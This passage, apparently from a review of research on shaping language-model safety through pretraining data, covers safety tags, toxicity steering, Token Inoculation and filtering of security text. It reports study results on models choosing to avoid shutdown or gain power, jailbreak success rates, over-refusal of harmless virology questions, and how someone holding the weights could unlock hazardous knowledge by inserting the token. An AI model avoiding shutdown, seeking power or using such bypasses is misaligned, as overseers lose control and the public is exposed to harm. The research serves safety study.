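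Maini and colleagues then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. After ordinary safety training, every version refused nearly all of them. The versions began to differ after the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
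| Pages scoring 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and SafeBeam | About 8% |

The model was slightly easier to misuse after filtering alone, but the five-point rise could be due to chance, since Fraser and colleagues saw larger gaps between runs with different random seeds. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to attribute to chance. General ability doesn't explain either change, because average scores on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%.

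The last row combines the tags with a different way of generating text, so the tags alone may not account for the whole drop. The timing of the tags seems to matter, because about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the team introduced them only during instruction tuning.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, studied timing more closely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added the rewritten and tagged material. With ordinary generation, the models that had seen only safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, adding the material from the start worked better, probably because the model had longer to connect the tag with harmful content. These results support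 the finding about filtering, but the study reuses the earlier one's data and tests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Adding abuse to make it easier to suppress

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added abusive text without rewriting or tagging it. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, the public web collection, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in five-point steps.

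Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Each concept roughly corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, but the model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every *j* other than *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity is highly entangled, suppressing it also disturbs whatever overlaps with it. In a toy model, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement.

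The 4chan posts might therefore give a model a cleaner concept of toxicity. Simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect toxic text were indeed slightly more accurate when the model had been trained on the posts. The team then tried steering, which shifts the model's activity away from the toxic direction while it writes.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity of output (0–100) | Error in predicting ordinary text |
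|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. But with weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general language ability. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text, and larger shares made toxicity harder to suppress. With preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, the best share was 10% or 15%. The added 4chan text helped little with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

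They also tested resistance to jailbreaks. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 92 of 200 prompts (46%) against the clean model and 77 (38.5%) against the model trained on 10% 4chan text. The difference could be due to chance.

The study gives developers a reason to tolerate some abusive text but little reason to add attack code, because its results don't carry over easily to exploits. Toxicity here is mostly a matter of tone, and a model gains no dangerous skill by reading more insults, whereas more exploit code would probably also teach it to write exploits. A 10% share is also far more than exploit code is likely to reach in a web crawl.

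### Stories about how AI systems behave

Filtering had a better effect in a study of a different kind of text, writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up its behaviour from such writing. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

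The team then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 31% after filtering and to 9% with the added stories of good behaviour, but rose to 51% with the added stories of bad behaviour.

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models at 45% and 51% may have been choosing largely at random. The 9% is much stronger evidence that the documents changed the model's choices. Misaligned choices also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a second set of questions with no matching documents. This suggests the model did more than learn the answers from the thousands of documents the team had written for each question in the first set. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, so shared wording may have contributed a little to the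 second drop.

Much of the effect persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as spreading them throughout. The added documents lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points.

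For security text, the main lesson of the study by Tice and colleagues is that pretraining can shape a model's disposition as well as its skills. The study doesn't show that exploits have this effect. The researchers prompted the models to act as AI assistants, and the documents described AI assistants, so the connection was direct. An ordinary exploit doesn't describe an assistant or include a decision about whether to help somebody. The closest security equivalent would be stories in which an AI system finds a serious flaw and reports it responsibly, but the study didn't test the effect of such stories separately.

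The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the team fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data. A developer therefore can't rely on the examples to protect a model from later fine-tuning on insecure code.

### A token that marks hazardous sentences

The warning tag in Safety Pretraining marks what a model should avoid. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) use a token to separate a model's knowledge from its output. Their method, Token Inoculation, borrows from inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to training examples and omits it when people use the model.

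The method trains a finished chat model in two stages. First, the model continues pretraining on biology papers in which a special token comes before each hazardous sentence. It then trains on questions about the same material, paired with the hazardous answer if the token comes just before the answer and with a refusal if there is no token. The public service never inserts the token, so the model normally refuses.

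To decide which sentences to mark, Lee and colleagues compare two groups of sentences, one with terms for manipulating organisms in a laboratory and the other with terms from clinical medicine. If *e*(*s*) is the list of numbers that an embedding model gives for a sentence *s*, and *m* and *c* are the averages for the laboratory and clinical groups, the hazard score is

*h*(*s*) = cos(*e*(*s*), *m* − *c*),

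which is high when a sentence resembles the laboratory group more than the clinical one. Marking every sentence above 0.15 covered 40.5% of them. The score is crude. One marked sentence merely lists the immune cells that control infection with the Epstein–Barr virus.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B. The table's first two result columns come from multiple-choice tests, and the rest come from written answers. The general score is an average over MMLU questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science. The unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a model's internal representation of a hazardous subject.

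| Treatment | Hazardous questions correct | General score | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous answers with usable detail | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7 | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2 | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9 | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7 | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% |

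The 17.9% score is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The model retained its knowledge of the biology. When the team supplied the token, the model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, about as many as the original model.

Plain refusal training blocked more hazardous answers but badly damaged general performance. However, its score on the team's combined measure of safety and usefulness varied widely across three runs (mean 0.42, standard deviation 0.35), so its general score of 47.9 may average some reasonable runs with some very poor ones. The methods were closer on written answers, where Token Inoculation scored 0.87 on the combined measure and plain refusal training scored 0.76.

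The Token Inoculation model still refused nearly a third of the virology questions, which stand in for harmless questions close to the hazardous subject. The unlearned model refused none. It mostly gave wrong answers to the hazardous questions, but some of those answers contained details that could help an attacker.

### Does a model refuse better when it knows more?

Lee and colleagues think the refusals are more precise because the model knows the hazardous answers. To test this, they randomly varied the share of correct answers following the token from 30% to 100%. They kept the retained material, the refusals and the other training settings the same. They trained five models at each of five levels and left out one run whose refusal rates fell outside their limits.

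They measured precision with a score they call refusal selectivity:

1 − (share of benign questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused).

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. For the written answers in the table, Token Inoculation scores 1 − 30.1/87.9, or about 0.66, and plain refusal training scores about 0.49.

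Models that answered more of the hazardous questions correctly with the token present refused more selectively. The rank correlation was 0.54, and 0.68 in a version with longer written answers.

The evidence for a causal effect is somewhat weaker than those correlations suggest. The researchers randomised the share of correct training answers, not the knowledge each model ended up with. In the version with longer answers, selectivity had a correlation of 0.52 with the randomised share, only just statistically significant with 15 runs. Wrong answers could also have confused the models in ways unrelated to their knowledge. Every model's pretraining data had already covered the subject, so the experiment can't establish how selectively a model would refuse if it had never seen the hazardous material.

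The token-filtered medical models seem to contradict the theory, because they learned to refuse health questions well despite having seen much less medical text. Rathi and Radford note that this differs from what other researchers found for toxicity. Their result and Lee and colleagues' can both be right if they concern different distinctions. Unfamiliar words may be enough for a model to tell a health question from a cooking question, but probably not to tell dangerous virology from harmless virology. A security assistant would need to make the finer kind of distinction, since most of its users ask about attacks.

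### What the cybersecurity version marks

Lee and colleagues also tried Token Inoculation on cybersecurity. They built the hazard score the same way, but compared sentences about hands-on, low-level attacks with sentences that discuss security conceptually or defensively. With a threshold of 0.20, the token marked 34.9% of the sentences in 849 documents.

On multiple-choice questions with Qwen2.5-14B, the method again kept more useful knowledge than the alternatives at the same accuracy on hazardous questions. It needed more support than in biology, so the team added 4,173 unmarked security documents to the continued pretraining and about 3,000 benign security questions to the fine-tuning. They explain that harmless knowledge is closer to hazardous knowledge in security than in biology, so the model would otherwise refuse too much. The test measures only knowledge, not whether the model would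 write a working exploit.

The score mostly measures operational detail. Some of the terms that define a practical sentence are also common in debugging and low-level programming. A defender's proof of concept would probably score high, while a criminal's advice on choosing ransomware victims could score low because it contains nothing technical. Purpose affects the score somewhat, since the team places defensive discussion in the low-scoring group. But a detailed defensive procedure fits partly in both groups, and its technical wording may determine its score.

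A sentence also gets the same score wherever it appears, so the vendor's copy of an exploit scores the same as the copy on a criminal forum. If the model learns to refuse whatever resembles the marked text, it will refuse penetration testers as well as criminals. The provider could avoid this by checking customers' identities and inserting the token for those it trusts. It would then judge purpose by the customer's identity and would only need to mark operational detail in the training data.

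### When to remove and when to mark

Token Inoculation protects only a model whose weights stay private. Lee and colleagues assume that outsiders see only the model's output and the probabilities behind it. Someone with the weights could put the token at the start of the model's answer and recover the hazardous knowledge without any training. On a public service, typing the token into a question doesn't help a user, because the model has learned to respond to it only at the start of its own answer. In a test with the token in the question, the model refused slightly more often than usual.

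Whoever runs the model can turn off SafeBeam and steering. Without steering, the 4chan-trained model would be more toxic than one trained on clean text. The rewritten pages and refusal conversations are more durable because their effect is in the weights. That effect held up well after fine-tuning on mathematics, but Maini and colleagues don't report a test of fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples, which does far more damage.

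Removing the material leaves no such switch, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining better than models with safeguards added afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi found that also training against the removed documents made medical knowledge harder to restore, especially in larger models. Restoring it took about 3 times as much fine-tuning in the smallest model and about 20 times as much in the largest. With RMU, it took less than 1.5 times as much at every size. Even the largest amount of fine-tuning used only about as much text as 20 books.

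For a model with public weights, removing harmful material is the better choice if an attacker can't easily replace what was removed. Exploit code is often easy to replace because so much of it is public, and Moonshot's model kept most of its attack skill after the company removed security data. Removal could still help with obscure flaws, but it is likely to protect less well against hacking than against the use of a rare laboratory technique.

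Marking makes more sense for a company that runs its own model, particularly one with many customers in security. It also makes labelling mistakes easier to correct. If a filter wrongly deletes the only public analysis of a flaw, the model never learns from it, but the model still learns from a wrongly marked analysis, and the provider can make it available later. However, Lee and colleagues found that marking too broadly reduced accuracy on harmless virology. A company that marks material also has to keep its weights secure, because anyone who stole them would get a model with all its hazardous knowledge intact.

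None of these studies compares removal and Token Inoculation on the same corpus. Lee and colleagues compare their method with unlearning and refusal training, but not with a model that never saw the hazardous text. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering the most harmful material, rewriting some of the rest and adding good examples. A developer could divide security documents in this way, but would have to choose between removing and marking each document, because Token Inoculation depends on training the model to predict the answers it must refuse, which it can't learn from deleted text.
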